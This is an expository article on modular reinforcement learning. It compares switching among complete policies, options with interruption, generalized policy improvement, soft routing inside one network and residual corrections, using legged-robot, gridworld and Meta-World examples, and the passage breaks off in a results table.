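# Switching between full policies, soft routing and local corrections in modular reinforcement learning

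## Where a policy can be divided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. In the simplest systems, one neural network turns what the agent observes into what it does. Modular reinforcement learning divides that job among several parts. Researchers hope that this will keep one skill from damaging another, reduce the experience an agent needs, or let people see which part produced a given behavior. They disagree about where to divide the job. A designer can switch between several complete controllers, mix specialized parts inside one network, or leave a working controller unchanged and train a small correction to it. A larger undivided network may also do just as well.

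### States, rewards and policies

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a *state* $s_t$, a description of its situation, and takes an *action* $a_t$. For a legged robot the state includes joint angles, body speed and the ground underfoot, and the action is typically a list of target positions for the joints. A real robot observes only part of its state (a camera can show stairs clearly but gives poor information about friction), so $s_t$ below stands for whatever information the agent has. After each action the agent receives a *reward* $r_{t+1}$, a single number that might, for example, be positive for forward progress and negative for a fall. The agent tries to maximize the return, $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps later counts about a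 third as much.

A *policy* $\pi$ maps what the agent observes to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy could pick the highest-valued action each time, and Q-learning estimates those values from experience. Robot joints allow infinitely many actions, so comparing them directly is impractical. Many systems therefore train a second network beside the policy, called the *critic*, to estimate how much future reward an action will bring.

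A *policy gradient* method uses such estimates to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction of steepest increase, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the situations and actions the policy runs into. Actions that bring more reward become more probable. The update touches every parameter that helped produce the action, and here the case for dividing a policy begins: in a single network, a lesson about ice changes the same weights that store the lesson about stairs.

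### One robot, built four ways

Suppose a legged robot must cross flat ground, stairs and ice. A fast, even gait suits flat ground, but the robot needs high steps on stairs and short, careful steps on ice. In the formulas below, $\pi(s_t)$ is the action a policy outputs, or its average action if the policy is random.

One design trains three complete policies, each able to control the robot by itself, and adds a selector $\kappa$:

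$$a_t = \pi_{k_t}(s_t), \qquad k_t = \kappa(s_t) \in \{1,2,3\}.$$

Here $k_t$ is the index of the active policy. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (2026) comes close to this with a humanoid robot that has five experts, one each for rough ground, stairs up, stairs down, gaps and hurdles, and a classifier trained on terrain labels available only in simulation. The true label selects the expert during training, so the experts are not exposed to the results of a wrong classification until the robot runs on the classifier's own predictions.

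Another design keeps one network and divides its interior into $n$ modules with soft routing:

$$a_t = g\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(s_t)\, f_i(s_t)\Big).$$

Each module $f_i$ computes a list of numbers, and the router gives it a positive weight $w_i$, with the weights summing to 1. The remaining layers $g$ turn the weighted mixture into an action, so no module can produce an action by itself. *VMTS* (2025) uses four experts of this kind on a two-legged robot. Their weighted outputs form an internal encoding for the policy rather than joint commands.

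A designer who already has a decent walking policy can freeze it and learn only a correction:

$$a_t = \pi_{\text{base}}(s_t) + \pi_{\text{res}}(s_t).$$

The base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ stays fixed, and the residual policy $\pi_{\text{res}}$ adds small changes to the joint targets. Ideally, these changes are close to zero on flat ground and larger on ice.

The last design makes no division:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t),$$

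with all the parameters $\theta$ available on every terrain. This is the ordinary choice. *Quadruped Agile Locomotion* (2026) describes a plain multilayer network as the dominant design for the policy in agile locomotion, so the divided designs have to earn their extra complexity.

Affonso, Angarola and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Jerk in Check*, ran something close to this comparison on a four-legged robot that had to handle flat ground, stairs, gaps and obstacles to climb. They retrained each competing design with the same rewards and protocol. On a simulated course that combined the training terrains with two unfamiliar segments, softly routed experts finished 14 of 15 runs, a selector over separately trained specialists finished 11, and a single network trained to imitate those specialists finished 8. The selector had the advantage of being given the true terrain label. Fifteen runs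 are too few to read much into the difference between 14 and 11, but the difference between 14 and 8 is less likely to be chance.

Comparing the routed experts with a single network trained directly by reinforcement learning is more informative. With a depth camera, the experts averaged 96.3% success over the six training terrains and the single network 88.5%. Without the camera, the robot could not see the terrain ahead, and the experts did worse than the single network, at 77.8% against 83.0%.

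### The unit, the combination and the duration

The four designs differ in what the unit is, how the units combine, and how long a choice lasts. A designer can decide each of these separately, but discussions of modularity often conflate them.

| Design | Unit | Combination | Duration of a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Complete policy | Choose one | One step or many |
| Soft routing inside a network | Module | Weight all | Usually one step |
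| Base policy with correction | Complete policy plus residual policy | Add | Base always active, new correction each step |
| Undivided network | Whole network | None | No choice to make |

It can be hard to tell whether a module is a complete policy. Each expert in the robot of Affonso and colleagues outputs a full set of joint targets, as a complete policy would, but the experts learned only as parts of a blend, and none had to control the robot's walking on its own. When the researchers gave every expert the same weight, success fell to 2.2%, which rules out the plain average as a controller. Testing whether a given expert is a complete policy would require running it by itself.

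*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) defines two rules for combining the same set of parts. Under hard selection, a selector draws one part and takes the action from it. Under soft selection, it takes a weighted average of the action probabilities of all the parts. The older names for these rules are command arbitration and command fusion. The parts include trained policies, hand-written rules and a searchable database of past behavior, so weighting is not confined to the inside of a network. When weights sum to 1, giving more weight to one part leaves less for the others. When a correction is added to a base policy instead, the base policy keeps its full contribution however large the correction grows.

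How long a part keeps control also varies. Ring and Schaul note in *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems* that when each part has its own subgoal, it usually keeps control until it reaches that subgoal. Their own system chooses again at every step. An option is a complete policy that includes rules for where it may start and when it ends, so its duration is part of its definition. Choosing at every step lets the robot react as soon as a foot slips, but it can also make the robot switch rapidly back and forth between two gaits at the edge of the ice.

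### Three early systems

The idea of experts under a gate comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, observed that one network trained on different subtasks at different times learns slowly and generalizes poorly. They proposed several expert networks plus a gating network, which is a router. Whether the experts specialize depends on how their errors are scored. Let $d$ be the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ its weight. Earlier systems scored the blend, $\|d - \sum_i p_i o_i\|^2$, which tends to produce experts that depend on one another, because each learns to cancel the error the others leave and a change in one shifts the target for the rest. Jacobs and colleagues scored the experts separately, $\sum_i p_i \|d - o_i\|^2$, which requires each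 to produce the whole answer and so pushes toward experts that can work alone. Their experiments used a refined version of this score that makes the best-fitting expert learn faster early in training.

"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the method on telling apart four vowels spoken by 75 people. Mixtures of four very simple experts needed 1,124 passes through the training data on average, against 2,209 for an ordinary network with roughly as many parameters. Both classified 90% of the test cases correctly, so the mixtures trained faster but were no more accurate. Only two or three experts ended up with significant weight, whether a mixture began with four or eight.

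Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, carried the gate over to reinforcement learning. A simulated robot in an 8-by-8 grid room had to visit location A, B or C, or run through a sequence such as A and then C. Each expert was a table of Q-values. At every step the gate picked one table, and a separate bias term $K$ was added to its output:

$$Q_{\text{sequence}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{subtask}}(s,a) + K.$$

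Singh proved that, under certain conditions on rewards and costs, $K$ depends on the sequence and on the position within it, but not on the state or the action. It therefore changes the values of all the actions equally and preserves their ranking, so the robot can reuse its route to C unchanged in any longer sequence. Although the gate chose a table at every step, it kept the same one for seven actions in one trial of "A and then C", because its inputs were the task command and a record of subgoals already reached.

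The benefit depended on the tasks having parts to share. On the three single visits alone, a system with a preassigned table per task learned faster, since Singh's gate needed time to learn which table to use for each task. With the three sequences added, the gated system again started worse but then learned all six tasks rapidly, while the other system learned the long sequences slowly. A further run showed that separate tables do not guarantee that earlier skills are preserved. Singh trained one table on reaching C, then added a second table and the task "B and then C". When the first table kept learning, it lost part of its skill before the gate had learned how to divide the task between the tables. Freezing the first table prevented this loss.

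Singh's gate relied on being told the task. Doya, Samejima and colleagues (2002), in *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that cue with prediction. They paired each controller with a model that predicts how the state will change, and let the accuracy of the model set the controller's weight:

$$a_t = \sum_i \lambda_i(t)\,\pi_i(s_t), \qquad \lambda_i(t) = \frac{e^{-e_i(t)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-e_j(t)^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

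Here $e_i$ is the size of model $i$'s latest prediction error, and $\sigma$ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the best predictor. The scheme suits ice, which a camera may miss, but it can respond only after a foot slides. A model that learned on dry ground will then predict badly, and control will shift toward whichever controller has the better model. To discourage rapid switching, Doya and colleagues also let the previous weights influence the new ones.

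In their hunting task, a hunter chased prey that moved in one of four diagonal directions on a small grid. The system came close to the theoretical minimum number of steps, while ordinary Q-learning and a modified version of Singh's method did clearly worse. Modularity does not explain all of this advantage, because the system also used its models to look one step ahead. Its weights also retained information about which way the prey was moving, whereas the ordinary Q-learner had only the prey's current position. The second task was to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor. Two controllers learned this faster than an undivided actor and critic. Eight controllers also learned faster than the undivided system, but their progress varied more from run to run.

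### Meta-World and what to measure

Much of the recent evidence comes from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which one robot arm performs 50 tasks, such as closing a door or picking up and placing an object. MT10 uses 10 of the tasks and MT50 uses all 50. The agent trains on the whole set, is tested on the same tasks with varying goal and object positions, and is scored by its average success rate. It is also given the current task's identity as an input, so it avoids the perceptual problem that the legged robot has at the edge of the ice.

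Scores from different papers are not always comparable. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the Meta-World benchmark's reward functions had changed without documentation. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward peaked at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10. In a table published in 2024, soft modularization, a network of softly routed modules, scored 71.8% on MT10, while two newer methods scored 85.4% and 88.7%. When McLean and colleagues ran all three on the new rewards, with ten random seeds each, soft modularization scored 84.9% and the newer methods scored 73.6% and 83.2%, so part of the apparent progress in architecture came from the change in reward.

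Besides the success rate, three quantities matter for comparing the designs. The first is *interference*, the drop in performance on one task that comes from learning another. It can be measured by comparing the robot's success on stairs before and after it trains on ice, or by comparing the success on stairs of a policy trained only on stairs with that of a policy trained on everything. Interference can also be observed inside the network, when the gradients of two tasks point in opposing directions and an update for one undoes an update for the other.

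*Sample efficiency* is the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a set level of performance, which is different from computing time. It matters because methods that learn without a model of the world can need hundreds of millions of samples, as Wolf and Musolesi point out.

*Interpretability* is the hardest of the three to define. One test is whether the active part predicts something a person can name, such as policy 3 running when, and only when, the robot is on ice. Another is whether disabling a part causes the expected failure. A system can perform well and still do poorly on the first test. Ring and Schaul trained eight modules to move a small window across a black-and-white image toward rewarded squares, then mapped which module won at each position. The winners were scattered across the map and formed no visible regions, though the image was random and so had no natural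 regions to find.

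## Switching between complete policies

People who favor complete policies want to build an agent one skill at a time. An engineer can train and test a stair policy on stairs alone, and later swap in a better one without touching the policy for ice. Training one skill doesn't change the weights that store another. Some skills need no learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the example of a hand-written controller that docks a robot with its battery charger and works only where the charger is in sight. The drawback is that somebody has to produce every policy.

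*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) argues on software engineering grounds that programmers should be able to combine policies written by different people without rewriting them. In its test case, a simulated bunny on a 5-by-5 grid has to find food and avoid a wolf. The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner handling both tasks faces 25³ = 15,625 states. Separate policies for finding food and avoiding the wolf each need to track only the bunny and one other object, which leaves 25² = 625 states for each policy. Simpkins and Isbell call these policies modules, but each is a complete policy because it can choose the bunny's actions by itself.

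Picking from a list is also easier for the selector than controlling every joint. In *Hierarchical Visuomotor Control of Humanoids*, Merel, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained policies for a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom to imitate motion-capture clips of two to six seconds, then cut those policies into 0.09-second fragments. A selector with a camera view and a memory chose among 105 to 359 fragments, depending on the task. In a maze where the humanoid had to collect balls, the selector learned to turn sharply enough to collect them room by room, while a single network trained from scratch failed completely. The selector had an advantage because its fragments contained information about human movement that the single network lacked. Still, nobody had trained the fragments to follow one another. Another controller, with hand-designed transitions between four behaviors, moved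 more gracefully and learned faster at first but ended with lower scores.

### Options and interruption

Sutton and colleagues define an option as $o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is its policy, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends when the agent reaches state $s$. For a stair-climbing option, $I$ might contain the states with a step just ahead, and $\beta$ might be 1 on level ground and 0 on the stairs. A single action also counts as an option, which always ends after one step.

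Let $\mu(s,o)$ be the probability that the selector picks option $o$ in state $s$. If the option runs for $k$ steps, its value is

$$Q^\mu(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^k V^\mu(s_{t+k})\big],$$

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_{o} \mu(s,o)\,Q^\mu(s,o).$$

The first part is the reward collected while the option runs. $V^\mu(s_{t+k})$ is the value of letting the selector choose again in the state where the option ends, and the factor $\gamma^k$ discounts it for the time the option took.

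Holding each choice for several steps can make planning much faster, but the selector is still limited by its options. Sutton and colleagues showed this on a grid of four connected rooms, with options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. When the goal was at an exit, two rounds of computation with these options produced a complete and optimal plan, while two rounds with single steps reached only the cells nearest the goal. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the exit options alone could not solve the task, so they had to add the single steps back.

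The agent can also learn about options it is not running. If several options would take the same action in a state, the outcome of that action can update the value of each. Sutton and colleagues proved that these updates converge to the correct values if the options have deterministic policies and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Running an option to its end can be wasteful, however. Suppose that halfway through option $o$ the agent reaches a state where

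$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s),$$

meaning that continuing is worth less than letting the selector choose again. The *interruption theorem* of Sutton and colleagues states that ending the option in such states never lowers the value of any state. The value rises strictly wherever the agent has some chance of running into an interruption. To see why, imagine that the agent may interrupt only the current option and must behave as before afterwards. Where it interrupts, it gets $V^\mu(s)$ in place of the smaller $Q^\mu(s,o)$, and nothing else changes. This can only help, and the same argument then applies to the next option and every later one.

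In one example, an agent crosses an open plane using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for its own landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. When the agent could interrupt a controller before reaching its landmark, it cut the corners and took 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best route using unrestricted movement. This took little extra computation because the agent reused values it already had. In another example, interruption meant that a sliding mass no longer had to come to rest at a halfway point, and its travel time fell from over 200 steps to 121.

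The theorem assumes the values are correct. With estimated values, small errors can trigger needless switches, and on a physical robot a badly timed switch can cause instability. The humanoid experiments by Merel and colleagues provide some evidence on how long each fragment should run. Fragments longer than one step helped early exploration but lowered final performance.

### Generalized policy improvement

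An agent can also combine complete policies without training a selector at all. Suppose it has $n$ policies and knows, for each, the Q-value $Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ on the current task. It can look for the highest number across all policies and all actions, and take that action:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *generalized policy improvement* and proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best single policy in every state. Write $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ for the largest of the $n$ Q-values. After the agent takes $a$ and lands in $s'$, the rule picks the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, so for every policy $i$

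$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\max}(s',a')\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\big] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

Following the rule for one more step and then committing to the best single policy is therefore no worse than committing now. Repeating the argument delays the commitment further, until discounting makes its effect on the return negligible. Following the rule forever is therefore also no worse than committing now. It is strictly better than each individual policy if different policies are best in different states.

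If the Q-values are estimates with errors of up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.4 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$.

All the Q-values also have to refer to the same task, and evaluating every old policy on each new task could take a lot of computation. Barreto and colleagues reduce this computation for tasks that differ only in their rewards. They describe each step by a list of features $\phi$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi \cdot w$. For each policy, the agent learns *successor features* $\psi$, the expected discounted totals of those features. A new task has new weights $w$, and the policy's Q-value on it is $\psi \cdot w$. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the guarantee holds however the agent obtains its Q-values, so using successor features is optional.

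### Two policies in a corridor

A small example shows how a learned selector can succeed where this guarantee is of little use. A corridor has cells 0 to 10, and the agent can step right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching cell 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Policy A moves right only in cells 0 to 4, and policy B only in cells 5 to 9. From cell 0, each policy alone earns 0, because A stops in cell 5 and B never leaves cell 0.

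A selector can run A until cell 5 and then B. B needs five steps from cell 5, so $Q(5,B) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. A takes five steps to reach cell 5, so $Q(0,A) = 0.9^5 \times 0.9^4 = 0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. The first success raises the value of B in cell 5, and the second can carry that value back to A in cell 0. An ordinary Q-learner that updates one step at a time needs at least ten successes for any value to reach cell 0.

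Generalized policy improvement looks at the best Q-value that either policy gives to each action:

| Cell | Step right | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0 | Right |
| 5 to 9 | 0.66 rising to 1 | 0.59 rising to 0.90 | Right |

In cell 4 the rule does better than either policy, because one step right takes the agent to a cell from which B can reach the reward. In cells 0 to 3 all the actions tie. Each Q-value is the return from taking one action and then following a single policy forever, and no single policy reaches the reward after one action from those cells. If the agent breaks ties by staying, it earns 0 from cell 0. The guarantee still holds, because the best single policy also earns 0 from there.

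Repeating the procedure would solve the problem. If the agent evaluates its new policy and adds it to the set, stepping right in cell 3 has a positive value. Each round extends the solution by one cell, so reaching cell 0 takes four more rounds. A selector that learns the value of sequences solves the whole corridor with two choices.

### How designers build the selector

One approach trains the selector on reward while the policies below it stay fixed. Lin, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *HWC-Loco*, gave a humanoid robot one policy for following velocity commands in a humanlike way and another for recovering its balance. They trained the recovery policy under strong pushes, sensor noise and abrupt commands. The selector then learned which policy to run at each step by maximizing

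$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_{\text{task}} - \mathbb{1}[k_t \neq k_{t-1}] - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{failure}]\big)\Big],$$

where $k_t$ is the active policy and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each switch costs one unit of reward, which discourages rapid alternation. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much a failure, such as a fall, counts. At $\alpha = 200$, training became unstable and the robot overly cautious.

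On simulated stairs at high speed, the command-following policy alone succeeded in 72.6% of runs and the switching system in 84.3%. Under strong sudden pushes, the figures were 58.1% and 81.3%. With switching, the robot followed its commands slightly less closely, and its tracking score on the fast stairs fell from 1.11 to 1.07. These results are good evidence for adding a recovery policy but weaker evidence for switching itself, because Lin and colleagues did not report how the recovery policy performed alone or how a single policy trained on the same disturbances would have performed.

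A value estimate can also trigger the switch directly. *Agile But Safe* (2024) does this for a four-legged robot running among obstacles. A learned network estimates whether the robot can keep using its fast policy without colliding, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimate crosses a threshold. This resembles the interruption rule, but the switch depends on safety instead of total reward.

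*MoRI* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a selector to choose between two policies for a robot arm, one that imitates human demonstrations and one trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The selector learns to favor the policy whose actions vary less in the current state, without using task reward or a value estimate. On four physical tasks, with 20 trials each, the imitation policy alone averaged 37.5% success, the other policy 77.5%, and the two together 97.5%. The policies complemented each other best when putting a block in a drawer, where they scored 80% and 60% alone and 100% together. The system mostly used the imitation policy to open and close the drawer and the reinforcement learning policy to pick up and place the block. When inserting plugs into sockets, the two together scored 95% and the better policy alone 90%, a difference of only one trial in 20. The two policies were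 not fully independent, because Xu and colleagues penalized the reinforcement learning policy for straying too far from the imitation policy.

### When policies have different reward scales

Policies trained separately may use different reward scales, which distorts any selector that compares their own values. Suppose the wolf-avoiding policy was trained with rewards ten times larger than those used for the food-finding policy. A system that adds up their Q-values will then nearly always choose the wolf-avoiding policy's action, although the larger numbers reflect only a difference in units. Generalized policy improvement avoids this by evaluating every policy on one shared reward, but that requires computing new values for all of them.

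Simpkins and Isbell cite an earlier result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, who applied Arrow's theorem on voting to action selection. With three or more actions, no rule for combining the policies' preferences can satisfy five desirable conditions at once. The rule should work for any set of policies and pick an action whenever all of them prefer it. Its choice between two actions should not depend on a third or change when one policy's values are rescaled, and no policy should always get its way.

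Simpkins and Isbell's method, Arbi-Q, adds a selector that learns which policy should control the agent in each state. The selector has its own reward, based on the agent's overall goal, and does not use the policies' Q-values. In a test where a bunny had to find food and avoid a wolf, the selector received 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf-avoiding policy's rewards by ten, Arbi-Q did as well as before, while a system that added the policies' Q-values settled at a lower score.

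This robustness requires someone to write the extra reward. The selector may also need to consider the full state, which loses part of the reduction in size gained by dividing the problem. With two policies and four actions, the selector's table of values is still half the size of an undivided learner's.

Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed that Arbi-Q tolerates mismatched rewards, but found that it learned slowly and settled on inferior behavior in all three of their test domains. They blame the hard choice. The wolf follows the bunny almost constantly, so giving full control to the food policy is dangerous and giving it to the other policy means going hungry. A compromise, such as the safe step that also leads toward food, may be neither policy's first preference. Their own system, GRACIAS, trains a network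 on the overall reward to weight the policies' Q-values differently in each state:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i(s_t)\,Q_i(s_t,a).$$

GRACIAS learned faster than Arbi-Q and reached better results, even with badly mismatched rewards. Wolf and Musolesi found a similar pattern when they combined rules, trained policies and stored experience. Hard selection made training noisier and limited performance in all four of their environments, while weighting the parts worked well. Both results count against strict switching where goals compete at the same moment, but they matter less for the corridor, where only one policy is useful at a time. The undivided network that Gupta and colleagues included learned more slowly than GRACIAS but eventually reached similar performance.

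### Why learned options collapse

In most of these systems, somebody decides in advance what each policy is for. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, tried to learn the options' policies, their termination rules and the selector together, from the task reward alone. Their method, option-critic, improves each option's policy with a policy gradient. For the parameters $\nu$ of the termination rule, the gradient is

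$$\nabla_\nu J \;\propto\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\nu \beta_\nu(s',o)\,\big(Q(s',o) - V(s')\big)\big].$$

The update makes option $o$ less likely to end when continuing with it is worth more than choosing again, and more likely to end when continuing is worth less. This is a gradual, learned version of the interruption rule.

But if the selector always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s')$ equals that highest value, and the difference in the brackets can never be positive. Training therefore never makes the option last longer in any state, and any slight disadvantage, including one caused by estimation error, makes it end sooner. In time the options may end at nearly every step. The task reward does not prevent this, because it does not penalize switching. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, also describes the opposite failure, in which one option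 runs through every episode. The task reward does not penalize this either, since a sufficiently flexible policy can solve the whole task by itself. An option that does slightly better early on may also be chosen more often and so receive most of the training.

The best-known remedy for constant switching is a *deliberation cost* $\eta$, which *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb et al., 2017) used to make options last longer. It changes the difference in the brackets to $Q(s',o) - V(s') + \eta$. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets the cost as a margin by which a new option must beat the current one. The right margin depends on the task. In cell 5 of the corridor, where A stands still, running A for one step too long lowers the value from 0.66 to 0.59, so a margin above about 0.07 would encourage the agent to keep running A there. *Opportunity-Cost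 Option-Critic* (2026) proposes adaptive switching costs instead of a fixed one.

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) questions whether the learned termination rule is worth repairing. Option-critic's best-known result is that performance improves as the number of options grows. Liu and Jing got the same improvement when they forced every option to end after each step, so longer-lasting behavior could not explain it. They traced the benefit to poor exploration inside the options. In about three fifths of the states in a typical option, the policy had settled on the first action that looked good and stopped learning. With more options, the chance that all of them failed in the same state fell from 59% to 4%, and performance tracked this drop. When Liu and Jing restored exploration, one option was enough to solve the task.

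Their finding weakens the case for discovering options from a single reward, but it does not apply to policies that designers train for different purposes. Lin and colleagues prevented their two policies from merging by training them on different objectives before adding the selector. Merel and colleagues fixed the duration of each fragment in advance. Xu and colleagues trained the selector with an added term that pushes it toward using the two policies equally on average.

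### Choosing among whole language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same design to language models, each of which can answer a question by itself. *Router-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to coordinate a pool of others. Over several rounds, the coordinator can query a model from the pool, add the reply to its own text, and then query another model or give a final answer. Its reward depends on whether the output has the required format, whether the final answer is correct, and how much the calls cost. As with Arbi-Q, the selector learns from the overall result, so the models in the pool don't need a common scale of values. But the coordinator never fully hands over control and can combine several replies, whereas the selector in HWC-Loco gives one policy at a time control of the robot's joints.

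## Soft routing among modules inside one network

Two tasks may have movements in common even when they can't share a complete policy. Closing a drawer and closing a window, for example, both require a robot arm to reach for a handle, make contact and push. Two separate policies would each have to learn those movements from their own experience. One ordinary network could learn them once, but the tasks might interfere with each other. Routing among modules is a compromise in which several tasks can use the same module, and the router sets how much each task relies on it.

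Earlier modular networks often needed an engineer to define each module's role, for example by assigning one module to each robot and one to each task. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead let training determine these roles by learning the modules and the router together from the task rewards. They argue that such modules are easier to share than complete policies because no module has to work alone.

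### Inside soft modularization

The design has a base network, which turns the state into an action, and a router, which sets the strength of the connections between the base network's modules. Two ordinary layers first turn the state $s$ into a list of $D$ numbers, $f(s)$. The task enters as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which task it is, and another layer turns this into a list of the same length, $h(z)$. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, written $f(s) \odot h(z)$, so the task can strengthen, suppress or flip each feature of the state. From the product it computes a score for every connection between the first two layers of modules:

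$$p^{1} = W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(s)\odot h(z)\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_d$ is a matrix of learned weights. With $n$ modules per layer there are $n^2$ connections, so $p^1$ holds $n^2$ scores. For later layers, the router also takes in the scores of the layer before, using a second learned matrix $W_u$:

$$p^{l+1} = W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big((W_u\,p^{l})\odot f(s)\odot h(z)\big).$$

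Each router layer has its own copies of these matrices. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights. For each receiving module $i$, the weights on all the sending modules $j$ add up to 1, and the module's input is the weighted sum of what they send:

$$\hat p^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{e^{p^l_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{p^l_{im}}}, \qquad g_i^{l+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat p^{\,l}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_j^l\, g_j^l\big).$$

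Here $g_j^l$ is the input to module $j$ in layer $l$, and $W_j^l$ contains that module's weights. The summed outputs of the last layer's modules give the mean and spread of the action. Every step is differentiable, so one gradient can train the modules and the router together. The critic has a similar structure with separate weights.

Easy tasks can also dominate training. Yang and colleagues used *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic and rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. A number $\alpha$, the temperature, sets the size of this bonus, and SAC raises it when the policy becomes less random than a set target. Yang and colleagues gave each task $i$ its own temperature and weighted its loss, the quantity that training reduces, by

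$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha_j}}.$$

A policy that has mastered reaching acts with little randomness, so its temperature is high and its weight is low. This leaves more of each update for harder tasks, such as picking up and placing an object. With only two tasks, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1, the weights would be 0.40 and 0.60.

### A forward pass with two modules per layer

Yang and colleagues tested two networks, and the shallower one has two layers of two modules each. This example uses the same layout, but each module outputs one number instead of 256.

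Suppose the state features are $f(s) = (2, 1)$ and the task is to close a drawer, with $h(z) = (1, -1)$. Their product is $(2, -1)$, which ReLU turns into $(2, 0)$. The router multiplies this by its learned matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} p_{11}\\ p_{12}\\ p_{21}\\ p_{22}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0\\ 0 & 1.1\\ 0 & 0\\ 0.7 & 1.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1\\ 0\\ 0\\ 1.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

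For the first module in layer 2, the softmax turns the scores 1.1 and 0 into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. For the second module, it turns the scores 0 and 1.4 into weights of 0.20 and 0.80.

Both modules in layer 1 receive $f(s)$. If module 1 has weights $(1, 2)$, it outputs $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$. If module 2 has weights $(-1, 3)$, it outputs $-2 + 3 = 1$. The inputs to layer 2 are then

$$g_1 = 0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 1 = 3.25, \qquad g_2 = 0.20 \times 4 + 0.80 \times 1 = 1.6.$$

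If the modules in layer 2 multiply their inputs by 0.4 and 0.5, the mean action is $1.3 + 0.8 = 2.1$.

If the state stays the same but the task changes to closing a window, with $h(z) = (-1, 1)$, the product becomes $(-2, 1)$. ReLU gives $(0, 1)$, and the scores are 0, 1.1, 0 and 1.4. The first module in layer 2 now uses weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so its input falls to 1.75, while the second module's input stays at 1.6. The mean action is $0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5$.

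The two tasks still share every module. Raising the output of module 1 by one unit would raise the action by 0.4 for the drawer and by 0.2 for the window. An update for the window therefore still changes module 1, but affects it less. Soft routing can reduce interference in this way without removing it.

### Results on Meta-World in 2020

Yang and colleagues trained each design with three random seeds and tested every task 100 times per seed. In the "multi-head" network, each task has its own last layer and shares the rest. The mixture of experts blends four full-size networks. The hard router picks one of four modules in each of four layers. "Fixed" means each task's goal stays in one place, and "varied" means it moves.

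| Average success (%) | MT10 fixed | MT50 fixed | MT10 varied | MT50 varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 44.0 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 28.3 |
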